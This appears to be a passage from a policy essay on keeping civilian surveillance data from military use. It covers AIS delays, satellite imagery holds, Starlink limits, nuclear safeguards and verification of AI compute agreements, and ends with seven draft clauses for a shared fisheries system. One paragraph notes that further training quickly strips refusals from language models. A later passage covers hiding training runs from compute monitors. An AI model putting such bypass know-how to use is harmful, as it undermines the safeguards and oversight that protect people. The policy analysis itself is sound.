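Global Fishing Watch publishes its AIS fishing data with a delay of 72 hours. The delay matters because a boat can move in the meantime. If it travels at *v* knots for *t* hours in an unknown direction, it can be anywhere in a circle with this area:

area = π × (*v* × *t*)²

The table applies this to a boat travelling at 10 knots. The last column assumes a patrol aircraft that can scan 8,000 square nautical miles an hour, an invented round figure, and doesn't account for the boat's movement during the search.

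| Delay | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Time to scan it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.5 | 20 | Seconds |
| 6 hours | 60 | 11,300 | 1.4 hours |
| 24 hours | 240 | 181,000 | 23 hours |
| 72 hours | 720 | 1.6 million | 204 hours |

The area grows with the square of the delay. After 72 hours it is more than twice the size of the Mediterranean, and the aircraft would need over eight days to cover it. A delay of six hours would barely hinder a force that has aircraft.

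The full circle overstates how much the delay enlarges the search, because coasts cut into it and boats usually have a destination. If the last message gave a heading that the searcher trusts to within 15 degrees on either side, only a twelfth of the circle remains. That is still about 136,000 square nautical miles, or 17 hours of flying.

Global Fishing Watch describes the roughly three-day delay as a "processing delay" in an automated pipeline, not as a safeguard, so an engineer who sped up the pipeline would reduce the protection without anyone having decided to. The delay also hinders only those who have no other source, and commercial services sell much fresher AIS positions.

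Publishing only coarse data can also limit military use. Global Fishing Watch's maps of vessel presence use one position per vessel per hour and display the result as a grid. The grid shows researchers where traffic is heavy but gives little information about where a particular boat is now.

Late data is a much bigger problem for a coast guard than for a researcher. The IMCS Network, an international network for fisheries enforcement, warns that delays can significantly affect operations that rely on a vessel's current location, but may matter little for investigating past offences or reviewing a ship's movements before it enters port.

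The six states could give their coast guards a live feed and everyone else the delayed one. But a coast guard is the service most likely to work alongside a navy, as the American one did in the Caribbean. The boats' only protection would then be the coast guard's promise not to share their live positions.

Delay does not hide ports or buildings, because they don't move and the area in the formula is therefore zero however long the operator waits. It doesn't hide habits either. Anyone with a year of late data showing that a skipper ties up at the same pier every Friday can guess where to look next Friday. A record of Israeli port calls, which could expose a shipowner's fleet to Houthi attack, is just as useful to an attacker three days later.

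At a fixed site, a delay hides only what has changed, such as which ships are at the quay today or whether yesterday's strike destroyed the crane.

### Satellite images in wartime

Governments have tried several ways to limit commercial satellite images, starting with caps on resolution. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a 15-metre fishing boat is 50 pixels long. At 2 metres per pixel it is seven or eight pixels long, and at 10 metres it is one or two, little more than a bright speck.

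The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment for years limited US companies' satellite images of Israel to a resolution of 2 metres. KeepTrack's *Planet Labs Blackout* reports that the regulator lowered the limit to 0.4 metres after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered better. By then, buyers could get sharper images from foreign companies. Sensors also keep improving. *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* (Jewett, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Finnish company Iceye announced radar satellites designed for a resolution of 11 centimetres.

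The United States can also order its companies to withhold images, a power known as shutter control that has been part of their licences since 1992. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the government has never formally used it. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution, which could work because there was only one seller.

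On 6 March 2026, a week into the war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that on 4 April the company told customers it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked all suppliers to do so. Vantor, its larger rival, also restricted access but said that it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request.

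The request was formally voluntary, but the government is these companies' largest customer, as researcher Ollie Ballinger points out in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

The hold probably did not keep much from Iran. Officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets, but in May CJR found no evidence that it had used any from American suppliers. Iran had its own satellite images. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the Washington Post located 128 that Iranian state-affiliated media had published and checked 109 of them against pictures from Sentinel-2, a civilian European satellite programme. The Post's reporters counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

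Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, told Ballinger and a co-author that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with images.

The length of the hold is also hard to explain by targeting alone. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and guessed that the indefinite hold came from embarrassment over what the images had revealed. He is probably right about the two weeks, because aircraft and missile launchers move within hours and older images already show the hangars. Fresh pictures of a fixed site mainly help an attacker see whether a strike worked, which is much less useful to know after two weeks. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. The government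 asked for more than a fear of targeting required, though this doesn't prove that it wanted to hide damage.

The restrictions hurt journalists and aid groups the most. Planet's images had previously helped reporters show that American forces probably carried out the strike that killed 175 people at an Iranian school. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most for checking official claims. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) lists other work that suffered, including assessments of displaced people's needs and monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme.

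In 2022 a senior Pentagon official said commercial satellite images had made it easier to disclose what the United States knew about Russia's plans for Ukraine, according to Nextgov's *As satellite images reshape conflict, security worries mount* (2022).

Withholding images, unlike deleting them, leaves the record intact. Кенер (2026) reports in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* ("250,000 images show the scale of destruction in Iran") that in early July Planet reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, which documented damage to nearly 800 military sites in Iran. Planet had imposed the restrictions within hours of each announcement, but users waited three months for the first large release. Access to images of the region was still only partly restored in November.

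Limits on satellite images work only to the extent that suppliers cooperate. Kelevitch writes that European export controls delayed images of the Gulf of Oman in July after a diplomatic request from Washington, so allies may impose limits too. But the limits also push customers to buy their own satellites. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites that the US government cannot switch off, although a Finnish partner helped to build them. Bill Greer, a former employee of Vantor's predecessor, is planning a satellite for journalists and aid groups through a nonprofit called Common Space. The project would need a base outside American jurisdiction, safeguards against misuse and money for a launch.

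### Answers, copies and stated purposes

A system can answer a query without releasing the data behind the answer. The police network that European countries agreed on at Prüm was designed this way. A police force that submits a DNA profile learns whether another country has a match, but must make a separate request for the person's name.

In fisheries, the system might report only whether an area contains a boat without AIS, but someone could still find the boat by asking repeatedly. Suppose it is the only such boat in a square of 100 by 100 nautical miles. The navy asks about the western half, then about half of whichever half contains the boat, and so on. Each answer halves the area, so 14 questions narrow 10,000 square nautical miles to less than one. A program could ask them all in seconds, while the boat hardly moves.

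A minimum area doesn't solve this if users can draw their own shapes. A user could ask about a whole reserve, then about the same reserve without its northern strip, and subtract to find out what is in the strip. To prevent this, the operator would have to accept questions only about fixed areas and limit how often each user may ask. An inspector would then know that somebody is fishing in the reserve, but not where to send the patrol boat.

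Separate copies reduce how much any one user can reach. A navy that took over one state's copy would see only that state's waters, not those of the other five. Copies in different formats are also hard to merge, a problem that delayed the Prüm network for years but is useful here. The same difficulty hinders legitimate cooperation, so a trawler that crosses a border at night disappears from one map before it appears on the next. Separation doesn't restrict what an owner does with its own copy. MILNET and the encrypted GPS signals are also forms of separation, and they mainly protected the military side.

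Under purpose-based access, users see data according to their role and the reason they give, and the system logs each request. Software can check that an inspector has an open case and is looking at the right reserve, but not what the inspector will do with a boat's position afterwards. The logs may still reveal that someone looked up 400 boats outside any reserve in a week, but by then that person already has the positions.

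Strict approval rules seem to limit use. The US Defense Intelligence Agency allowed only five searches of its American phone-location data in two and a half years. However, the agency reported that count itself, still had the data, and could have relaxed the rule at any time. Logs are also useful only if someone reads them, as Microsoft found with the Israeli military's account.

A user whose access depends on permission can easily lose it. After President Trump paused aid to Ukraine in 2025, the United States temporarily stopped sharing unclassified commercial images with the country.

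### Starlink's limits by area and speed

SpaceX has to know where a Starlink terminal is to provide it with internet service, so it can refuse service in chosen places. Three unnamed people told Reuters that in autumn 2022 Elon Musk, who runs the company, ordered an engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav in southern Ukraine, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces (Kyiv Independent, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could explain little, according to the Reuters text in the Daily Asian Age (2025).

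The episode is separate from a better-known one that September. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk said he had ordered coverage turned off around Crimea. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused to activate it.

In October 2026 SpaceX imposed a speed limit on Starlink terminals in Ukraine. Two Ukrainian drone specialists, one of them an adviser to President Zelensky, said the company had restricted terminals at the front and slowed the drones that relied on them, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Musk said that Ukraine had broken the terms of a civilian service by using it for offensive drone strikes and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole". Ukrainian officials disputed that Ukraine had broken the terms, according to ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated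 Starlink's terms of service* (2026).

Zelensky said the service was again running at the speeds Ukraine needed, but his adviser told the Associated Press that SpaceX had fixed the outages while keeping a limit of 100 miles per hour (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*).

A speed limit lets cars, ambulances and field hospitals stay connected, while an area limit would cut them off. It blocks only what flies fast, so slower drones and boats packed with explosives can still connect. It would be useless in the fisheries system because fishing boats and drug boats all travel below the limit.

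The terms of service alone had not prevented the use. They exclude both offensive and defensive weapons, although Musk has described the permitted use as "civilian or defensive". American forces' own contract terms did not prevent a similar problem. *Iran Used Elon Musk's Starlink to Attack US Forces* (Paoletto, 2026) cites sources of The Washington Post who said that early in 2026 these forces were flying one-way drones with Starshield, the military version of Starlink, on a cheaper plan meant for ground use, and that the terminals worked in the air.

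The same article reports that Iran used Starlink early in the war to command its forces and oversee attack drones. The claim comes from unnamed sources and is not tied to a particular attack. SpaceX could have used an area limit to block the whole country, but that would also have cut off Iranian protesters, who used the network to get around their government's internet shutdown. The Trump administration had asked Musk to help those protesters.

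Musk also has his own motive for limiting military use of Starlink. He argues that it may serve military infrastructure, but that using it for offensive strikes would make the satellites legitimate targets. Under the law of armed conflict, however, a network that coordinates troops in defence can also be a military objective.

An area limit would restrict the system to detecting vessels in the six fishing states' own waters. A navy could not then use it off another coast, but could still use it fully inside those waters. Inspectors would lose sight of trawlers that wait just outside the boundary.

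### Limits inside a model

The developers of the fisheries detector could choose not to train it on warships. It would then mark a frigate as an unknown vessel or a large trawler. Inspectors may then send a patrol after a warship by mistake, because warships can legally sail without AIS and the patrol couldn't recognise one on the screen. The omission would also do little to protect a fishing boat that a navy wants to attack, since the detector is built to find fishing boats.

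A technical limit on a model lasts until the operator changes it, as long as the model stays on the operator's machines. Once the weights are public, anyone can train a copy further to remove the limit. A German team needed only about half an hour of labelling to adapt a disaster model to Ukrainian cities, and adding a warship category to a ship detector would be a comparable task.

Developers can also train language models to refuse requests. Further training usually removes these refusals quickly, because the model's weights still contain the knowledge it was trained to withhold. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data tends to be a more lasting limit, because users have to supply the missing material themselves. Neither method holds indefinitely against someone with suitable examples and enough computing power, so both protect mainly against casual users. A licence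 that forbids military use adds only a legal restriction.

### Building the purpose into the design

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) argues for designing purpose limitation into a system from the start. Longo, who works at Tilburg University, studies drone swarms that help emergency services find survivors. The argument begins with small choices, such as which alerts a designer puts first on a screen. An organisation writes its procedures around that screen, and after some years people take the result for the normal way to handle a crisis. Data, algorithms and categories also move between uses. A system that maps floods may later help to watch a border, and a category for vulnerable people can help someone find easy targets.

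Longo argues that a safeguard at a single point will fail. Some swarm systems measure an operator's fatigue so that software can take over tasks. Even if the screen explains each handover, the employer could use the same readings to decide promotions unless the way the organisation stores and shares them prevents it. Longo therefore says developers should, "where feasible", design data architectures, access rights and interfaces to support purpose limitation.

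The argument comes from a review of existing literature that tests no such design. Longo also lists how to secure purpose limitation as an open question. The research is part of STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops swarms for both armed forces and emergency services, so military use would not be mission creep there. Still, Longo asks developers a question that is useful for any shared system, namely whether the same data fusion is supposed to find both "victims" and "enemy forces", and how they keep the two apart.

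The cases support Longo on timing. The Red Cross could keep fingerprints off its servers because it decided to before it registered people. The Afghan government collected its payroll records first, and once the Taliban had the database, no later policy could have kept the records from them. Hardware choices can also bind later governments, as when the US government ordered GPS satellites that could not degrade the open signal.

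Starlink and commercial imaging satellites give less support to the idea that a design can fix a system's purpose, because whoever holds the controls decides how to use them. Starlink's design lets SpaceX control where the service works, and American officials have asked the company both to cut off militias in Yemen and Lebanon and to switch the service on in Iran. American satellite licences had included shutter control, which lets the government restrict imaging, for over 30 years when the government got a broader restriction simply by asking.

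Software can check who is asking for data, how old and precise the data is, and which area it covers, but not why someone wants it. Technical limits therefore work best where civilian and military users need different things. Fisheries researchers can manage with a coarse, three-day-old map that is almost useless for attacking a boat at sea. But a coast guard needs a smuggler's position as quickly as a missile crew needs a target's. Any delay or blurring that stopped the missile crew would also stop the coast guard, so the six states would have to decide whom to trust with the live feed.

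## Inspection, contracts and the right to withdraw

Whatever design the six fishing states choose for their shared system, they will have to trust somebody with the live feed. Inspections, contracts and voting rules can help the states find out whether users have kept to the agreed purpose, and respond if they have not. For each control, it matters who notices a change of use, who can object, and what happens then.

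### How nuclear inspectors detect a diversion

Nuclear energy has the most developed system of this kind, because the same plutonium can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. In 2024 it applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

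The method is a form of bookkeeping. Each state declares its nuclear material and reports what comes in and goes out, and inspectors compare the books with what they count and measure:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 104 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. That may be theft, but a 1% error in weighing the receipts would amount to 8 kg. Seals and cameras help because they can show whether anyone opened a container between visits.

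Inspectors look for losses of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's planning also takes into account how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components if it had everything else ready:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
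| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times determine how soon inspectors need to detect a loss. A yearly visit would come far too late for plutonium metal. The experts who proposed the detection goals in 1977 offered them as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center.

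A state might take a significant quantity of nuclear material all at once or in many small amounts over a year. The gradual method resembles mission creep, since each loss can pass for a measurement error. The IAEA also plans for tricks such as false records, dummy fuel rods, and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection.

The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, finds that this system often identifies violations without getting them corrected. Iran is its main example, and war has added to the problem there. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. By November 2026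 the IAEA had been unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and its only inspections in the previous quarter were at an undamaged power plant.

### CIRUS and the promise of peaceful use

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water needed to run it. The American contract limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

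The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records the terms Canada had offered for its fuel. India would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel rods once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two governments would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although the terms acknowledged that nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made with Indian fuel in the same reactor. An American official told the Canadian embassy that this meant Canada had no safeguards.

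The Canadian diplomat privately agreed. Canada had signed the original deal in 1956 without safeguards and was by then too committed to insist on them. It feared that India would otherwise finish the reactor alone, and that a breakdown would damage Canada's reputation.

Ten years later, American officials suspected that India might develop a "peaceful" nuclear explosive, for example for engineering. State Department (1970) instructions to the embassy in Delhi set out the American view that such a device could not be distinguished from a weapon, so making one with CIRUS plutonium would break the contract. American officials told India this in November of that year. According to Firstpost, Indian officials answered that they did not intend to build weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

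India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS fuel, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American diplomatic cable from the same day, Schneider (1974) noted that India did not accept the American reading of "peaceful purposes". Schneider also cited a 1972 opinion of Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass the loss off as scrap.

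Foreign officials had noticed the danger and objected years before India's explosion, but the contracts gave them no way to enforce their objection. India did not have to deny what it was doing, because it could call the explosion peaceful. The European Space Agency's members later relied on the same flexibility in the word "peaceful".

The test led seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in London in 1975. The group's *Why was the NSG created?* lists three conditions of supply that an earlier committee had set. The buyer must promise not to use the goods for an explosion, accept IAEA safeguards, and impose the same conditions if it resells the goods. A ban on explosions is much harder to reinterpret than a promise of peaceful purposes, because it prohibits an act whatever the motive.

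The new rules also had weaknesses. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how France joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group only after Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, promised that the group would decide by consensus. The early guidelines therefore went no further than the most reluctant member would accept, and they are still voluntary. The group began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities only after the 1990–91 Gulf War revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. Years later it exempted India from that requirement.

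### Why a copied file leaves nothing missing

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium taken from a facility is no longer there. If a navy copied all 50 million ship positions in the fisheries archive, the archive would still hold 50 million, and the formula for unaccounted material would give zero before and after. Even daily checks of the archive's holdings would not reveal the copying.

Speed is another difference. A state needs months to turn plutonium in spent fuel into bomb components, which gives inspectors time to detect the attempt. A military can use a boat's coordinates as soon as it receives them, and may need only one position.

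The operator can make copies of its archived records traceable by putting a few tiny, harmless errors in each state's set, such as a position shifted by ten metres, and recording which state received which errors. If a copy turns up somewhere else, the operator can tell from the errors whose it was. This helps only if someone finds the copy, and files on a military network are seldom found. The operator would also have to keep the errors out of the live feed, which rescuers may depend on.

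Trained models pose much the same difficulty. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model with enriching uranium, but finds no nuclear counterpart to publishing a model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone with moderate expertise can use the model without the computers that trained it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that AI chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border cannot find them as they can uranium.

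Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" reply that a model may be intangible, but building a powerful one takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this argument and points out that the first nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors before they expanded. Most recent proposals start with chips, which can be counted.

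### Proposals for checking AI computing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors re-run some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the remaining unexplained computing time is too little for a forbidden project.

A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days (10,000 chips × 720 hours). If inspectors can confirm how 7 million of them were used, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs a million.

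The same check would not detect a civilian model's move to military use. The German team that adapted a disaster model to Ukrainian cities trained it for about six minutes on one processor, which is about a tenth of a chip-hour. The 200,000 unexplained chip-hours would be enough for about two million such runs.

Other proposals would monitor the chips from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using power consumption to tell whether chips are developing a model or running a finished one. It also recommends cameras, inspections to find undeclared data centres and, following IAEA practice, checks of building plans for hidden rooms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia chip. These include measurements of training runs hidden inside work that the operator had declared as answering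 users' requests.

Such measurements may reveal what kind of calculation a chip performs, but they can't show what the calculation is for, because a ship detector does the same arithmetic for a fisheries inspector as for a missile crew.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a group of computers. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and any change to the data produces a different code, so a record that an operator later altered would not match its fingerprint. The method does not cover undeclared computers. For the fisheries system, it could at least stop an operator from secretly editing the log of who asked for what.

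Of these proposals, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of purpose. It considers how to enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research, and concludes that if a model is capable of such research, inspectors need to ensure that nobody uses it that way. For targeting, inspectors would probably have to read soldiers' questions and the model's answers, which no army at war is likely to allow.

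Most designs therefore still rely on people. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include on-site inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also expects whistleblower programmes to work when the computing is spread over many small sites. The record on civilian systems fits this reliance on people better than it fits chip monitoring. Journalists revealed the Israeli recordings on Microsoft's cloud, the sale of prayer-app data and the Chinese military tool built on Llama, and no auditor had found any of these uses first.

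### Audit rights and licence terms

Canada's 1960 terms amounted to an audit clause that left the audited party in charge of the audit. A useful clause lets the supplier choose the auditor and the date, covers everything the system produces, and allows the auditor to publish a separate report if the two sides disagree.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) draft licence terms for universities whose research could have military uses. The customer may not use the technology for listed purposes, such as mass surveillance of political opponents, or pass it to anyone likely to do so. The customer must also report each year on where and how it uses the technology, let the university audit it, and pay for any harm that a violation causes.

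A yearly report can arrive almost a year after the change it describes. A duty to give 60 days' notice of any new use would let the other parties object before that use begins. The limit on passing data to others needs the same care, and the nuclear suppliers' rule is a good model. Under a similar rule for data, whoever receives a ship's position from a member state would also accept that state's obligations.

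Use-restricted licences for open-weight models give weaker control. Sahoo and colleagues want the websites that distribute models to make users certify how they will use them, block known violators and remove a model after abuse. They accept that users can lie, or copy a model and share it elsewhere.

The sources cite no case in which a university audited a licensee or won damages over military use. The enforcement documented in other sectors came from companies that still ran the service. Microsoft disabled accounts and SpaceX slowed down terminals, and neither had to go to court first. The chip maker u-blox and Meta could not cut off users in this way, because u-blox had already sold its modules and Meta had already published its model. A supplier that wants to be able to enforce its terms should therefore keep control of something the customer needs every day, such as a live feed or regular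 updates.

States can punish violations of their export controls. In the United States, according to Sahoo and colleagues, violators face fines of up to $300,000 per violation and up to 20 years in prison. But a government enforces these rules against its exporters and can license whatever it wants to send to its allies. Private contracts don't easily bind a government at home either, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

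### Who may change the purpose

Sometimes the members of a shared system will want to allow a military use, and they may have good reasons. The rules for changing the system's purpose should require them to decide openly.

If each of the six states independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a proposed military use, the chance that at least one blocks it under unanimity is 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%. If five of the six votes are enough, at least two states have to object to block it, and the chance falls to about 11%. Both figures would probably be lower in a war, because allies tend to share fears and put pressure on each other.

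The effect of unanimity also depends on what happens when members cannot agree. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, consensus let France hold back stricter controls, because the looser practice continued without agreement. In the fisheries system, unanimity would protect the limit, provided that military use is barred unless all members agree to it.

Members can avoid a voting rule by reinterpreting the agreed purpose without a vote, as ESA's members did without amending their convention. The rule should therefore cover reinterpretations as well as amendments. Members could also define the limit by whose needs the work serves, as CERN does, which leaves less room for reinterpretation.

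The ministry that controls the budget can withhold money from uses it dislikes. The Pentagon's control of the GPS budget, for example, limited the influence of civilian agencies. Expiry dates, such as the one on the EU's Horizon exception, force a new decision. A government can still renew an emergency measure every year out of habit, so renewal should require as many votes as the original decision.

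Published logs would let outsiders notice gradual change. If a navy's requests rise from three a month to 300, outsiders can ask why without first proving a violation. The categories have to be fixed in advance, or an agency can file new kinds of requests under an old heading. An independent board can then read the full log and question the users, which the public cannot do.

### The case for a veto

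Sahoo and colleagues want such boards to have veto power. They argue that civilian research reaches the military through identifiable decisions, which they call "veto points", such as a university accepting a defence grant, licensing an invention or signing a partnership. They say universities usually make these decisions without formal review. People write ethics statements, but nobody has the authority to stop the transfer.

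They support this with a simple model. If *n* people or organisations share responsibility, and each has a chance α of coordinating with the others, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

enforceable share = αⁿ⁻¹ ÷ *n*

With their values of α = 0.95 and *n* = 6, this gives about 13%. The model sets the share to 100% when there is a veto. The formula expresses the argument clearly but provides no evidence that a veto works.

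The paper's three cases of military use are also thin. They cover face recognition, research funded by DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and partnerships between universities and arms companies. The paper calls these cases historical but gives no dates and does not follow a particular grant, contract or decision from beginning to end. DARPA funds research to develop military capabilities, so its projects have a military purpose from the start. Face recognition comes closest to mission creep, since much of the early work was open academic research. However, one remedy the paper proposes for face recognition is to review papers before publication, although it says elsewhere that a veto should never apply to publishing.

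A useful precedent is the United States' rule that a researcher who wants to experiment on people with federal money cannot begin until a review board approves the study. Sahoo and colleagues, however, propose that a defence grant go ahead if the committee reviewing it does not decide within 30 days. In a war, a government could then get a grant through by keeping the committee from meeting. A deadline is reasonable, but if the committee misses it, military use should be refused.

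They also describe the consequences of nuclear violations as automatic. Iran's case does not support that, and they acknowledge that powerful states can shield their allies in the Security Council.

Their idea of who should sit on a board is stronger. They would give full votes to people whom military AI may harm, pay them for their time and let their own organisations appoint them. In the fisheries system, these members would be fishing crews from all six states, who know which boats belong where and have the most to lose if someone starts using the map to choose targets. They could still be outvoted on a board of eight that needed five votes for a veto, so they would need allies on it or a higher threshold for approval.

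### When leaving stops a use

A member that can neither prevent a change in use nor accept it can leave, which ends its own part but may not stop the use. Britain reportedly stopped sending intelligence on Caribbean drug boats, and the American strikes continued. Google left Project Maven, and other companies took over its work.

A state's withdrawal stops a use when the remaining states need a continuing supply from it that they can't replace. Suppose the six states run 30 coastal radars, and one state owns five of them. If its neighbours' radars cover three of the five areas that its radars watch, its withdrawal leaves only two areas without coverage. But if one of those two is the strait through which every boat passes, the withdrawal may be enough to stop the use.

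The effect of withdrawing also depends on what a state has contributed. A live position loses most of its value to an attacker within a day, so cutting off the feed quickly has an effect. But a model trained on the state's data, or a year of records of where each boat docks, stays useful after the state withdraws. Canada was in the weaker position with CIRUS because it had already delivered the reactor. It ended nuclear cooperation with India after India's nuclear test, but the reactor ran until 2010, according to the National Security Archive.

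Other members take a threat to leave seriously only if the state can leave without serious harm to itself. A fisheries agency that gave up its own radar software when it joined would be unable to use its radar data after leaving, and its partners would know this. Keeping a working national system would make leaving less harmful. A right to withhold particular data would reduce the harm further, because the state could use it without leaving.

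The right to leave also helps a state that wants to put the shared system to military use. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 with limited consequences, as Sahoo and colleagues note, and kept its nuclear knowledge. A navy could similarly persuade its government to leave the fisheries system and keep a copy of everything.

### Seven clauses for the fisheries system

The six states could put these controls into an agreement in plain words. Each clause would come under pressure in a war.

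1. *Members may use the system to find illegal fishing, rescue people at sea and study fish stocks. Nobody may use it to find, choose, strike or assess a target.* A government at war may claim that some fishing boats are scouting for the enemy and that watching them is ordinary fisheries enforcement.

2. *A member may pass data to another body, including its own navy, only if that body accepts these terms in writing. The member answers for any breach.* Governments can put a coast guard under naval command in wartime, and the US president can do so by order. An authorised user would then take its orders from the navy.

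3. *The system records every request and the reason for it. An auditor appointed by all six states reads the full log, may visit any user without notice, and publishes the number of requests from each agency every month. Staff may report breaches to the auditor without losing their jobs.* Commanders will object that the figures reveal their operations. Publishing them three months late would meet most of that objection, but a naval headquarters may still refuse to let the auditor in.

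4. *A new purpose, or a new reading of an old one, needs the votes of all six states and lapses after a year. If they do not vote, the answer is no.* A member under attack may ask for help that same night. The others can agree within hours if they all want to, but if one hesitates, the rest will be tempted to send the data privately.

5. *Fisheries and rescue ministries pay for the system and appoint its director. It may take defence money only after a vote under clause 4.* War moves money from fisheries to defence, and the defence ministry may be the only one able to replace a broken radar.

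6. *Any state may immediately stop sending its own live data to a particular user, or about a particular area, without leaving the system or giving a reason.* A stronger ally can answer by withholding something the state needs more, such as satellite images or air defence.

7. *A state that leaves deletes the other members' data, and they delete its data. The auditor checks both.* A state that leaves in order to use the data in a war has the least reason to delete it, and it can shut the auditor out on the day it goes. Since a hidden copy leaves no gap in anyone's records, the states would do better to keep only 30 days of tracks from the beginning, so that a departing member has less to take.
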